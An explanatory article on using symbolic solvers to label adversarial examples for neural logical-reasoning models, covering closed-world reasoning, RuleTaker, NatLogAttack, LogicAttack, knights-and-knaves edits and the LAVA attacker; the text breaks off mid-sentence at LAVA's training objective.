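# Using a symbolic solver to certify adversarial examples for neural reasoning models, and the limits of solver-verified labels

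## Rules, solvers and models that reason over text

A logical reasoning problem in text form consists of some premises and a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows from them. Researchers use such problems to test neural language models. They also attack the models by looking for small edits to a problem that make the model answer wrongly. A problem with such an edit is called an adversarial example. A small edit to most kinds of text leaves the right answer unchanged, but changing a single word in a logic problem can reverse it, so the attacker needs a way to find the right answer to the edited problem. One way is to use a symbolic solver, a program that decides by fixed rules whether a formal statement follows from others. The solver needs a formal version of the problem, and much of the discussion below depends on where that version comes from.

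### A five-line problem

Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, the paper behind LAVA (an attack that pairs a trained attacker with a solver), print a small problem of this sort. Cut down to five lines it reads:

1. Mark is smart.
2. Sarah is tall.
3. If Mark is smart then John is tall.
4. Tall people are nice.
5. Anyone who is not happy is smart.

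Lines 1 and 2 are facts. Lines 3 to 5 are rules, each with a condition and a conclusion. In formal notation, line 4 is nice(X) ← tall(X), where X stands for anybody. A set of facts and rules in this notation is a logic program. A query is a statement to judge against the program, such as "John is nice".

Answering that query by hand takes two steps. Line 1 meets the condition of line 3, so John is tall, and line 4 then implies that he is nice. The premises *entail* the statement, meaning it must be true whenever they are all true. This doesn't depend on whether tall people are nice in reality. A query's recorded answer is called its label, which here is True.

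### Closed and open worlds

"Sarah is smart" is harder to decide. It could follow only from line 5, which applies only if Sarah is not happy, and none of the five lines establishes whether she is happy.

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that cannot be derived from the premises is false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, motivated the convention with an airline's records. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Listing every connection that does not exist would be impractical, since negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. However, as Reiter stressed, the convention presumes complete knowledge of the domain.

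Logic programs apply the convention through negation as failure. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes the rule that one may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. "Sarah is happy" is not among the facts, and no rule can be used to conclude that anyone is happy, so every proof of it fails. The program therefore infers "Sarah is not happy", and line 5 then yields "Sarah is smart". The label is True only because nothing shows that Sarah is happy.

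Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute is unknown. *Closed World Assumption*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, calls this "the normal assumption for logic". In the example, all five lines can be true if Sarah is happy and not smart, and also if she is unhappy and smart, so the label is Unknown.

| Query | Closed world | Open world |
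|---|---|---|
| John is nice | True | True |
| Sarah is not tall | False | False |
| Sarah is happy | False | Unknown |
| Sarah is smart | True | Unknown |

Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* puts the closed-world reading in exact form. Collect every rule that concludes some statement a, call their conditions b₁ to bₙ, and read them together as an equivalence, a ↔ b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ: a is true if at least one of the conditions is, and otherwise false. A statement with no fact or rule behind it becomes equivalent to falsehood. For Sarah this gives

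happy(Sarah) ↔ false
smart(Sarah) ↔ not happy(Sarah)

and smart(Sarah) follows by ordinary logic. A closed-world label is therefore still a matter of entailment, but from more than the five lines. It follows from the five lines plus the claim that they are the whole story.

Two consequences matter for anyone who edits problems. First, a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Adding "Sarah is happy" changes the closed-world label of "Sarah is smart" from True to False. Second, replacing a rule with one that is equivalent in ordinary logic can reverse a label, because logic programming uses a rule only from condition to conclusion, as Brass (2017) points out in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*. In ordinary logic, line 5 is equivalent to "Anyone who is not smart is happy". If that sentence replaces line 5, a logic program fails to prove that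 Sarah is smart, concludes that she is happy, and labels the query False.

### What each kind of solver decides

A logic-programming engine such as Prolog takes a program and a query and checks whether the query can be derived from the program. It uses negation as failure, which treats "not q" as true when q cannot be derived. Its labels therefore follow the closed-world assumption that anything that cannot be derived is false. The engine may not finish. For example, given only the rule p ← p and the query p, a simple engine loops forever.

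Rules can also depend on each other through negation. The rules a ← not b and b ← not a imply only that a and b have different truth values, not which one is true. The rule a ← not a is worse, because its equivalence, a ↔ not a, is a contradiction. Dataset builders therefore usually require stratified programs, which give every query one definite label because no statement depends on its own negation through any chain of rules.

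A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. It can test entailment by checking whether the premises and the negation of the query are satisfiable together. If they are not, the premises entail the query. Suppose John is not nice. Then by line 4 John is not tall, by line 3 Mark is not smart, and line 1 contradicts that. No assignment works, so the premises entail "John is nice". *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2022) illustrates the same method on a similar toy problem. Rules about everybody first need a separate copy for each named person. An open-world label takes two solver runs. If the premises with "not Q" are unsatisfiable, Q is True; if the premises with Q are unsatisfiable, Q is False;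 if both combinations are satisfiable, Q is Unknown.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory (Barrett and Tinelli, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*). Arithmetic is a typical theory. A SAT solver treats the conditions x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1 as three unconnected variables that can all be true at once. An SMT solver combines the SAT search with a procedure for arithmetic and finds that no values of x and y satisfy all three.

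A first-order prover searches for a proof that the conclusion follows from the premises, and it can handle "every" and "some" without a list of the individuals involved. Given enough time, a complete prover will find a proof if one exists, but it may search forever if none does, and no design can avoid this in general. Recording a time-out as False or Unknown is therefore a guess.

Contradictory premises need a separate check, because in classical logic they entail everything. The encyclopedia article *Paraconsistent Logics* gives a short argument for this, which dates from the twelfth century. If A and not-A both hold, then "not-A or B" follows from not-A, for any B. But A rules out the first half, so B must hold. Adding "Mark is not smart" to the five lines, read as ordinary logic, makes them entail that Sarah is a bald eagle and also that she is not. The premises are then unsatisfiable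 even before a query is added, so every test for True succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that hidden contradictions in databases can generate spurious answers in the same way. A script that runs the test for True first and stops there will label every query True when the premises are contradictory. Checking that the premises are consistent before testing the query prevents this.

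The closed-world assumption can create a contradiction. Reiter's example is a database that holds only "a has property P or b has property P". Neither half can be proved from the database, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the database. Reiter showed that this cannot happen with consistent Horn databases, in which each clause has at most one positive statement.

### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

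In the RuleTaker dataset, a formal reasoner determines the labels before the examples are translated into English. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, wrote a generator that randomly samples a small logic program with up to 16 facts and nine rules. Some programs describe people with attributes ("Bob is big"), and others describe animals that chase, eat or like one another. The reasoner applies the rules until it derives nothing new, under the closed-world assumption and negation as failure, and the generator discards programs that are inconsistent or not stratified. It draws queries both from the statements that the reasoner derived and from those it could not derive, and balances True against False. Fixed sentence templates, such as "If [condition] and [condition] then [conclusion]", then turn the formulas into English.

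There are five sets of 100,000 questions, which differ in the length of the longest inference chain they require. After training on these sets, RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, reached about 99% accuracy on test questions. A version trained on chains of up to three steps still scored 97.6% on questions that needed five. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed that transformers, the neural architecture behind today's language models, can serve as limited "soft theorem provers" over language. They claimed only that the models reproduced the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and left open whether that amounts to reasoning.

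Some of their own results gave reason for caution. In problems without negation, they removed one sentence at a time and asked the question again. Removing a sentence that every proof of the answer used changed the correct answer from True to False. A theorem prover would have changed its answer every time, but the model did so in 81% of about 20,000 cases. Wording also affected accuracy. On problems paraphrased by crowdworkers, the strongest model trained only on template English scored 66.6%, while a model also trained on paraphrases scored 98.8%.

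The problems were also easy. Richardson and Sabharwal converted RuleTaker to SAT form and ran it through the solver Z3, which needed no search for the median problem. They then sampled harder problems in RuleTaker style. Two models trained on RuleTaker scored 97.5% and 98.7% on it, but 57.7% and 59.6% on the harder set, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. All of these scores come from models of under a billion parameters, from 2020 to 2022, trained on one narrow format, so they don't show what current models can do. They did create demand for attacks, because when a score of 99% depends so much on how the questions were sampled, researchers have reason to look for questions the sample missed.

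*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) trained a model to write proofs along with its answers, and rebuilt the RuleTaker data in two versions for that purpose. The closed-world version keeps the labels True and False. The open-world version adds Unknown, replaces negation as failure with ordinary negation, and allows negative facts and negative conclusions, which the closed-world version excludes as redundant. Both versions can use exactly the same kind of English, so a reader who doesn't know which version a problem comes from cannot tell whether the right answer is False or Unknown.

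The rebuilding also revealed faults in the original. Some RuleTaker programs contained rules such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which the formal language does not allow because applying them requires a list of everyone. (Line 5 above is similar, but it works for Sarah because the query names her.) A bug in the stratification checker had also let through a few programs with several valid sets of answers, and for those the dataset recorded only one answer as correct. So even in the most favourable setting, where the formulas come first and templates turn them into text, a solver-verified label could be wrong if the checks around the solver failed.

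### Adversarial examples and their labels

Gaskell and colleagues start from the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an input with a minimal change that preserves its meaning but makes the target model (the model under attack) alter its prediction. Work on text mostly assumes that a small change, such as replacing one word with a synonym, preserves meaning. That assumption is unsafe for logical problems, so an adversarial example here is an edited problem that the target model gets wrong, whether or not the edit changed the right answer. Applying this definition requires a correct label. If the recorded label is wrong, a model that reasoned correctly counts as fooled, and a model that overlooked the edit may count as robust.

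An example from Gaskell and colleagues shows how easy it is to get a label wrong by eye. They replace "Mark is smart" with "Mark is intelligent". A solver matches symbols and doesn't recognize synonyms, so line 3 seems to lose its support, and they conclude that "John is nice" is no longer entailed. But nothing shows that Mark is happy, so by line 5 he is still smart, which means that John is tall and therefore nice. The label is still True under the paper's own convention, though it would be Unknown under the open-world assumption. The mistake doesn't affect their method, which never relies on anyone judging a label by eye, and is a strong argument for using it.

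A solver would have got this case right if given the formulas, but the target model is given sentences. In RuleTaker, a template connects the sentences to the formulas. In other work, a language model or a human writer does this, which leaves more room for the two to differ in meaning. A solver's label is therefore proven only for the formulas, and it applies to the written problem only if the sentences mean the same thing.

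## How to know the right answer after an edit

A small edit to a logic problem can make its old label wrong, which Gaskell and colleagues call the logical inconsistency problem. They call an attack logically consistent when the recorded label is the correct answer to the edited problem, whether or not the edit changed the answer.

Suppose a model answered a True-or-False problem correctly before the edit. Its answer to the edited problem then falls into one of four cases:

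| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer stays the same | Model is right | Model is wrong |
| Right answer changes | Model is wrong | Model is right |

An attacker who keeps the old label scores the model correctly only if the edit preserves the right answer. If the edit changes it, the attacker marks the new right answer wrong and the old one right. To avoid this, the attacker can prove how a given kind of edit affects the label, or run a solver on the edited problem. Most attacks on text do neither and assume that the edit left the label unchanged.

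### Assuming that small edits change nothing

HotFlip and TextFooler are two well-known attacks of this sort. HotFlip originally used the target model's gradients to find the most damaging substitution. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, ranks the swaps by their effect on the model, and checks that the result is still grammatical and close in meaning. Gaskell and colleagues ran both against a RoBERTa-large model that was trained on RuleTaker and scored 99.3% before the attacks. Their version of HotFlip tried synonyms by brute force instead of using gradients, so both attacks replaced words with synonyms.

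With the old labels, HotFlip appeared to succeed 81% of the time and TextFooler 84%. Gaskell and colleagues then made the same substitutions in the logic programs behind the sentences and had a solver compute new labels. The success rates fell to 22% and 10%.

The drop understates the number of false successes, because recomputing the labels also adds some real ones, where the right answer changed and the model missed it. If the attacks made the same edits in both counts, then at least 73% of HotFlip's apparent successes and 88% of TextFooler's were cases in which the model changed its answer and was right to. (The solver treats a synonym as an unrelated word, which is open to dispute, and a reader who takes "intelligent" to mean "smart" would put the share lower.)

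Attacks on ordinary sentences have the same problem. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows several attacks on the premise "Betty lives in Berlin" and the hypothesis "Betty lives in Germany". The label is entailment, and each attack was supposed to preserve it. BertAttack, which substitutes words using a language model, put Betty in Prague. Another attack, Clare, put her in Australia, and TextFooler changed "lives" to "dies" in the hypothesis. The new words are related to the originals but aren't synonyms. An attack that looks for related words will find them, but entailment depends on finer distinctions.

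### Why judging by hand is not enough

One might hope to fix this by having a careful person read each edited problem. The slip about Mark in Gaskell and colleagues' own introduction suggests otherwise. Changing "smart" to "intelligent" removed the obvious proof that John is nice, but not the one that runs through "Anyone who is not happy is smart", so the label stayed True. (The full figure in the paper has a few more lines, but none of them mentions happiness, so the second proof works there as well.)

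A single proof is enough to show that a statement follows. Showing that it no longer follows after an edit requires ruling out every possible proof, not just the one the edit broke. People easily get this wrong because they tend to stop at the first proof they thought of, whereas a solver continues until it has tried every rule that could apply.

Edits can also interact. In the original problem, which includes the fact "Mark is smart", adding "Mark is happy" leaves the label of "John is nice" True because the original fact still supports it. Changing "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent" also leaves the label True if it is the only edit. Together, the two edits make the label False, because the problem no longer includes "Mark is smart" and the solver can no longer infer it from the absence of "Mark is happy". An attacker who makes several edits to one problem therefore cannot work out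 the label by judging each edit separately, even if each judgment is correct.

### Proving what an edit does

For some kinds of edit, one proof settles the label of every problem edited that way. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) used this approach for satisfiability in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked NeuroSAT, a neural network that predicts whether any assignment of truth values satisfies a formula. Each formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or".

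They call a class of edits sound if the attacker provably knows the right answer for every edited formula, and efficient if getting that answer takes no solver run. Their proposition lists three such classes, all of which preserve the label:

- If the formula is satisfiable and the attacker knows an assignment that satisfies it, the attacker may add and delete literals, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that this assignment makes true.
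- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may delete literals, as long as every clause keeps at least one.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may add, delete or change clauses, as long as some group of clauses remains that is unsatisfiable by itself.

The satisfiable case is easy to follow on a formula with two clauses, which Geisler and colleagues use to introduce the notation:

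(v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ ¬v₃) ∧ (v₁ ∨ v₃)

Setting v₁ true, v₂ false and v₃ true satisfies it. Under that assignment v₁ is the only true literal in the left clause, while both literals in the right clause are true. The attacker can therefore delete v₂ on the left, delete v₁ on the right, and add ¬v₂ on the right, which gives

(v₁ ∨ ¬v₃) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ v₃)

The same assignment still works, since v₁ satisfies the left clause and v₃ the right, so nobody needs to run a solver.

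Deleting v₁ from both clauses of the original formula leaves (v₂ ∨ ¬v₃) ∧ v₃. The old assignment makes the left clause false, so the proposition no longer applies, but the formula is still satisfiable by making v₂ and v₃ both true. Deleting v₂ as well leaves ¬v₃ ∧ v₃, which is a contradiction. The proposition covers neither formula, so determining whether each is satisfiable requires a new search for an assignment.

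The unsatisfiable cases also have short proofs. Deleting literals from a clause makes it harder to satisfy, so it cannot make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. Each clause must keep at least one literal because Geisler and colleagues count an empty clause as true, so emptying a clause has the same effect as removing it, which could make the formula satisfiable. (Logicians usually count an empty clause as false, which makes the condition unnecessary.) Adding clauses cannot make the formula satisfiable either, because any contradiction among the existing clauses remains.

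That last fact depends on ordinary logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. Under negation as failure, an added premise can remove one, as "Mark is happy" did above. A proof about edits holds only for the logic it assumes, so this one doesn't apply to RuleTaker, which uses negation as failure.

In return, the attacker gains speed. Geisler and colleagues ran 500 steps of gradient search on each formula without calling a solver, which they consider intractable for problems of realistic size. The attack lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy on formulas with 10 to 40 variables from 89% to 50%. On satisfiable formulas, changing 0.2% of the literals brought accuracy below 50%, while random edits made almost no difference.

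A proof can also cover edits that change the answer, if they change it in a known way. For example, adding a self-contradictory group of clauses to a satisfiable formula makes it unsatisfiable. Geisler and colleagues also treat the traveling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If inserting a new city between two neighbors on the best route adds less distance than inserting it between any other two cities, the new best route is the old one with the city inserted there. In all of these cases, the attacker has to start from a correct answer to the original problem, which Geisler and colleagues got from conventional solvers.

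### Inference rules applied to sentences

Zheng and Zhu apply similar reasoning to English. Their NatLogAttack uses natural logic, which works on the words of a sentence directly instead of translating it into a formula. If a dog runs, then an animal runs, so replacing a word with a broader one produces a sentence that follows from the original. Negation reverses the direction, so if the alien did not throw balls, it did not throw tennis balls. A parser works out the direction for each word, and the dictionary database WordNet supplies broader and narrower terms. The attack edits only the hypothesis.

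Its labels come from six rules that relate the premise P, the old hypothesis H and the new hypothesis H*. For example, if P entails H and H entails H*, then P entails H*. If P contradicts H and H* entails H, then P contradicts H*. Both rules are valid, as are the rules for turning entailment into contradiction and contradiction into entailment.

The two rules that produce neutral pairs are not valid in general, because they compare the new hypothesis only with the old one and not with the premise. Under the first rule, a neutral pair stays neutral if the new hypothesis entails the old one. But the premise "Anna is indoors" is neutral toward "Anna is reading" and contradicts the new hypothesis "Anna is reading outdoors". Under the second rule, an entailment becomes neutral if the new hypothesis is narrower than the old one. But the premise "A small dog runs" entails "A dog runs", and it still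 entails the hypothesis if the attack narrows it to "A small dog runs".

Zheng and Zhu excluded some conversions as unreliable, such as turning a neutral pair into an entailment. They also acknowledge that their rules for inserting and deleting modifiers do not guarantee a correct label. Adjectives are a standard problem, since a red car is a car but a fake diamond is not a diamond.

At least three crowdworkers therefore judged each attack, which counted as a success only if the model was wrong and most of the workers agreed with the intended label. By that measure, label-preserving attacks on the language model BERT succeeded between 36% and 57% of the time across four datasets, compared with 31% to 47% for TextFooler. So the workers' votes certified the labels, and the rules were mainly useful for generating good candidates.

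Zheng and Zhu's results also give a reason to want edits that change the label. On SNLI, a standard dataset of image captions paired with hypotheses, a successful label-preserving attack on BERT took about 43 queries on average, while attacks that turned an entailment into a neutral pair took about three. They attribute this to the models' reliance on surface features associated with the old label, since most of the words haven't changed.

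*LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) builds the rule into the problem. It takes a pair labelled as entailment, such as "An older man is getting a haircut" and "A man gets a haircut", and fits the two sentences into a pattern from propositional logic. For modus tollens, which goes from "if p then h" and "not h" to "not p", the new premise is "If an older man is getting a haircut, then a man gets a haircut; no man gets a haircut." The new hypothesis is "No older man is getting a haircut."

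One advantage of this over NatLogAttack is that the new label does not depend on the old one. The premise now contains the conditional "if p then h", so the conclusion follows from the form of the argument even if annotators mislabelled the original pair.

This depends on the sentences having that form. GPT-3 wrote the negations, and one of the researchers reviewed 500 of them and found about 98% correct. Some patterns need several negations. The destructive dilemma has four, since it goes from "if p₁ then h₁", "if p₂ then h₂" and "not h₁ or not h₂" to "not p₁ or not p₂". If errors occur independently at a rate of 2%, about 8% of those problems contain at least one bad negation.

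The wording of "or" is a subtler problem. Nakamura and colleagues write it as "either … or", which many people read as excluding the case where both halves are true. One of their patterns has the premise "if p then h" and the hypothesis "either not p or h". Suppose p is "an older man is getting a haircut" and h is "a man gets a haircut". If a young man is getting a haircut and no older man is, then "not p" and h are both true, so the premise is true but the hypothesis is false on the exclusive reading. A model that reads "either" this way and answers "neutral" has reasoned correctly, but the attack counts it as fooled.

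The practical effect of this is less clear. The reverse pattern, from "either not p or h" to "if p then h", is valid on both the inclusive and exclusive readings, so the ambiguity should not cause errors there. On the SNLI problems, GPT-3 erred more often in the ambiguous direction (55% against 35%), but GPT-4 erred more often in the reverse direction (30% against 11%), so the exclusive reading can't be the main source of GPT-4's errors.

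Across all patterns, the attacks on SNLI succeeded 76% of the time against a fine-tuned RoBERTa, 60% against GPT-3 and 20% against GPT-4. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the trend suggests that the patterns are less difficult for stronger models. GPT-4 still failed on about half of the modus tollens problems.

### Recomputing the label with a solver

The remaining option is to let the attacker edit the formal problem more or less freely and then solve it again. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which from what they say. In one two-person puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight".

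Write B for "this person is a knight" and S for the person's statement. Since a person is a knight exactly when the statement is true, the whole puzzle is a satisfiability problem:

(B₁ ↔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ↔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ↔ Sₙ)

Xie and colleagues make two kinds of edit to the logic. A statement edit picks a person and generates a new statement for them. A leaf edit changes a single basic claim inside an existing statement. In the example, a leaf edit changes one word of what Oliver says, from "Jacob is a knave" to "Jacob is a knight". The solver then goes through every combination of roles:

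| Oliver | Jacob | Original puzzle | Edited puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | No: Oliver would be lying | Fits |
| knight | knave | Fits | No: Oliver would be lying |
| knave | knight | No: Jacob would be lying | No: Jacob would be lying |
| knave | knave | No: Jacob would be telling the truth | No: Jacob would be telling the truth |

The program accepts an edit only if the original and edited puzzles each have exactly one solution and the two solutions differ. Otherwise it tries another edit, up to 2,000 times. Each puzzle needs exactly one solution because otherwise it has no single correct answer. The solutions must differ so that a model that recites the original puzzle's answer will be wrong on the edited one.

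The search always finds an acceptable statement edit, but it has fewer leaf edits to choose from. It found an acceptable leaf edit for only 76% of the two-person training puzzles, compared with 93% of those with three people and all of those with seven or eight. The leaf-edited set therefore leaves out about a quarter of the two-person puzzles, and these may not be typical of the rest.

Templates turn the puzzles into English, with 18 ways of introducing a statement. Xie and colleagues also edit the English text without changing the formula, so they don't need to run the solver again. They give the characters uncommon names, shuffle the statements, or replace knights and knaves with pairs such as saints and sinners.

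The drop in accuracy is measured mainly by a memorization score, the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after a slight edit. For Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, two fairly small models fine-tuned on the puzzles, the score reached about 50% on the eight-person puzzles from the training set. Edits to the logic lowered accuracy more than new names or a new order did. The fine-tuned models' accuracy was lowest, close to zero, when the rules were changed so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

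The size of such drops depends on how the model was trained. *Logic-RL* (2025) reused the statement and reordering edits to compare two training methods on these puzzles. The memorization score on training puzzles rose quickly with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on selected outputs. With reinforcement learning, the score barely rose and sometimes fell, while accuracy on new puzzles ended up higher.

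### Cost, range and trust

| Method | Cost | Edits it can handle | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the label stays the same | None | Only edits that really leave the answer alone | That small changes of wording never affect the logic |
| Prove the effect of a class of edits | One proof, then a quick check per edit | Only edits that the proof covers | The proof, usually the original label, and the match between sentences and formulas |
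| Recompute with a solver | A solver run per edit | Any edit that can be made to both the text and the formal problem | The solver and its conventions, and the match between sentences and formulas |

Running a solver often takes little computation. With eight islanders, there are 256 combinations of roles, which a computer checks almost instantly, although each extra person doubles the number. Computation becomes a serious concern in the setting Geisler and colleagues studied, where the formulas are large and each requires hundreds of search steps. A proof is the better choice there, although it covers only formulas that meet its conditions.

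For short text problems, the range of edits a method can handle matters more. Deleting a premise may or may not change the answer, depending on the rest of the problem, and no simple rule predicts which. Assuming that the answer stayed the same is sometimes wrong, and a proof that edits preserve the label has to exclude edits that might change it. A solver can compute the answer after these edits as it does for any other problem.

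Researchers can also combine the methods. If a proof implies that an edit preserves the label but the solver returns a different one, the solver, the proof or the code that applies the edit has a bug. This check takes little effort and catches errors that would be hard to notice in a large dataset.

Newer work tends to mix methods. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from 2026, describes a growing body of work that uses the logical structure of existing benchmarks to generate edited problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) edits competition mathematics problems with the help of annotated symbolic solutions, and reports that frontier models lose accuracy on the results. Some of its edits rename variables, which provably preserves the answer if done consistently. Others add plausible but irrelevant information, which requires someone to judge correctly that the information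 is irrelevant. Others remove premises so that the problem has no solution, which requires experts.

A solver would remove the need for such judgments, but only if the problem has a formal version and the attacker makes the same edit to it. If the change to the formula differs even slightly from the change to the text, the solver's label will be correct for the formula but may be wrong for the text. To avoid this mismatch, Xie and colleagues edit the formal puzzle and generate the text from it, while Gaskell and colleagues limit their attacker, LAVA, to edits that a program can make to the text and the formula at once.

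## LAVA: a trained attacker paired with a solver

Gaskell and colleagues built LAVA (Logically consistent AdVersarial Attacker) to attack models trained on RuleTaker. To their knowledge, no earlier attack had used logically consistent labels. LAVA's attacker is a neural network that chooses how to edit each problem. It learns from the target model's answers which edits tend to cause mistakes.

### The loop

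For each problem, LAVA goes through six steps:

1. The attacker reads the query and the premises.
2. It gives every available edit a probability, and a random draw with those probabilities settles which edits to make.
3. A program applies the chosen edits to the English text and to the logic program behind it.
4. ProbLog, a version of Prolog that can also handle probabilities, computes the new label from the edited logic program.
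5. The target model reads the edited text and outputs a probability for True and one for False.
6. The attacker adjusts its weights so that edits which led the model towards the wrong answer become more likely.

"Wrong" in step 6 means wrong according to the label from step 4. The target model is already trained, and its weights stay fixed. LAVA is a black-box attack because it uses the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. In principle, it works on any model that sorts text into two classes, provided that every problem comes with a logic program.

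Training the attacker takes little compute, with five passes over the data on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory. The main experiment takes one to two days with the paper's public code, *LAVA* by alexgaskell10, including the training of the target model.

### Three kinds of edit

The attacker chooses from three edits and cannot write its own sentences. Fixed templates carry out the edits, so the result is always grammatical and looks much like the target model's training text.

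| Edit | Name in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the query | QuesFlip | "John is nice" becomes "John is not nice" |
| Delete a premise | SentElim | "Tall people are nice" disappears |
| Replace a fact with a rule that yields it | EquivSub | "Sarah is tall" becomes "If Mark is smart then Sarah is tall" |

Negating the query always reverses the label in RuleTaker, because under the closed-world assumption exactly one of "q" and "not q" is true. (Under the open-world assumption, an Unknown query would stay Unknown.)

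Gaskell and colleagues say the replacement edit preserves the label. The new rule's conditions are other facts from the same problem, so if "Mark is smart" is a fact, the rule still yields "Sarah is tall", with a proof one step longer. They call the effect of deletion unpredictable and include a solver for that reason.

### One attack in detail

The paper prints one successful attack, picked at random. The original problem has 13 premises, seven of them facts:

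| Person | Stated facts |
|---|---|
| Charlie | blue, furry |
| Dave | big, smart |
| Erin | big |
| Fiona | blue, round |

The other six are rules about everybody:

- red(X) ← round(X)
- smart(X) ← red(X)
- furry(X) ← smart(X)
- nice(X) ← furry(X), smart(X)
- furry(X) ← nice(X), red(X)
- big(X) ← nice(X), furry(X)

The query is "Dave is not big". Its label is False, and the target model answered correctly.

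The attacker made seven edits. It negated the query, which became "Dave is big". It replaced three facts with rules:

- smart(Dave) ← blue(Fiona), furry(Charlie)
- big(Dave) ← round(Fiona), furry(Charlie)
- big(Erin) ← round(Fiona), big(Dave)

And it deleted "Charlie is blue", "Charlie is furry" and "Fiona is round".

With the replacements alone, "Dave is big" is still true, because Fiona is round and Charlie is furry. What happens next depends on which facts the attacker deletes:

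| Deleted after the replacements | "Dave is big" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | The new rule for big(Dave) applies |
| "Charlie is blue" | True | No rule uses this fact |
| "Fiona is round" | True | Dave is still smart, so he is furry, then nice, then big |
| "Charlie is furry" | False | The new rules for smart(Dave) and big(Dave) both need it |
| All three | False | As above |

The solver therefore labels the edited problem False. The target model answered True.

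The original problem contained two proofs that Dave is big. One was the stated fact, and the other inferred from "Dave is smart" that he is furry, then nice, then big. Neither used Charlie, so deleting "Charlie is furry" from the original would not have affected them. After the replacements, both proofs depended on Charlie being furry, so deleting that fact broke both. The other two deletions and the new rule about Erin did not affect the label, although they may have affected the model.

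The label is False before and after the attack because negating the query made the answer True and the deletions made it False again. An attacker that kept the old label would have been right by luck, and one that accounted only for the negation would have wrongly labeled the example True.

### When replacements go in a circle

The new rule about Erin has "Dave is big" as a condition, and the attacker had replaced that fact too. A new rule can therefore depend on a fact that is no longer stated. This caused no problem in the example, but the paper describes nothing that would prevent two replaced facts from depending on each other.

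Suppose a problem states the facts a and b. The attacker replaces a with "if b then a" and b with "if a then b". Each rule needs the other to apply first, so neither ever applies. Under the closed-world assumption, a and b are now both false, even though the attacker deleted nothing and either replacement alone would have left both true.

So replacement preserves the label only if the replaced facts can be ordered so that each new rule uses only facts that are still stated or come earlier in the order. A solver can then recover the replaced facts one by one. For example, the order "Dave is smart", "Dave is big", "Erin is big" works as long as the facts about Fiona and Charlie are still stated.

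Circular rules aren't necessarily rare. If the attacker replaces two of a problem's seven facts with rules, and each rule draws two conditions at random from the other six facts, each rule has a one in three chance of depending on the other replaced fact. The chance that both do, making them circular, is one in nine. The original label still holds if the two replaced facts can be derived another way or if the query doesn't depend on them.

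ProbLog recomputes the label after every attack, so none of this makes LAVA's labels wrong. An attacker that called the solver only for deletions, on the assumption that the effect of the other two edits is known, would record some wrong labels.

### How the attacker chooses its edits

For a problem with N premises, the attacker has 2N + 1 outputs, each a probability between 0 and 1. Every premise gets one output for deletion and one for replacement, and the last output is for negating the query. The problem about Dave has 13 premises and so 27 outputs. (Six of these are for replacing rules, which the replacement edit doesn't cover.)

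The attacker's design comes from PRover (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), a model that answers RuleTaker queries and outputs a proof with each answer. PRover predicts whether each premise belongs to the proof, and LAVA's attacker similarly predicts which premises to edit. The two tasks are related because deleting a premise can make a derivable statement underivable only if some proof of the statement uses that premise.

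The attacker feeds the query and the premises into a transformer as one text. It averages the resulting vectors over the words of each sentence, which gives a single vector h per sentence. A small network then turns h into a probability:

μ = σ(W₁ ReLU(W₂h + b₂) + b₁)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the three edits has its own network. The negation network takes only the query's vector as input, and the other two take only the premises' vectors.

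A random draw, not the attacker, sets the conditions of a new rule. The attack on Dave therefore depended partly on luck. The attacker's outputs could favour turning "Dave is big" and "Dave is smart" into rules, but chance made both rules depend on Charlie being furry.

Gaskell and colleagues allow at most three deletions and three replacements per problem. If no premise is both deleted and replaced, the problem about Dave has about 27,000 possible sets of edits, even without counting the possible conditions. Trying them all would take a separate query to the target model for each set, whereas a trained attacker can make a reasonable guess at the first attempt.

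### The objective

Write q and c for the original query and premises, and q′ and c′ for the edited ones. Let p_A(q′, c′) be the probability that the attacker produces this edited problem, and p_T(ŷ | q′, c′) the probability that the target model gives to the answer ŷ. The attacker's training maximises

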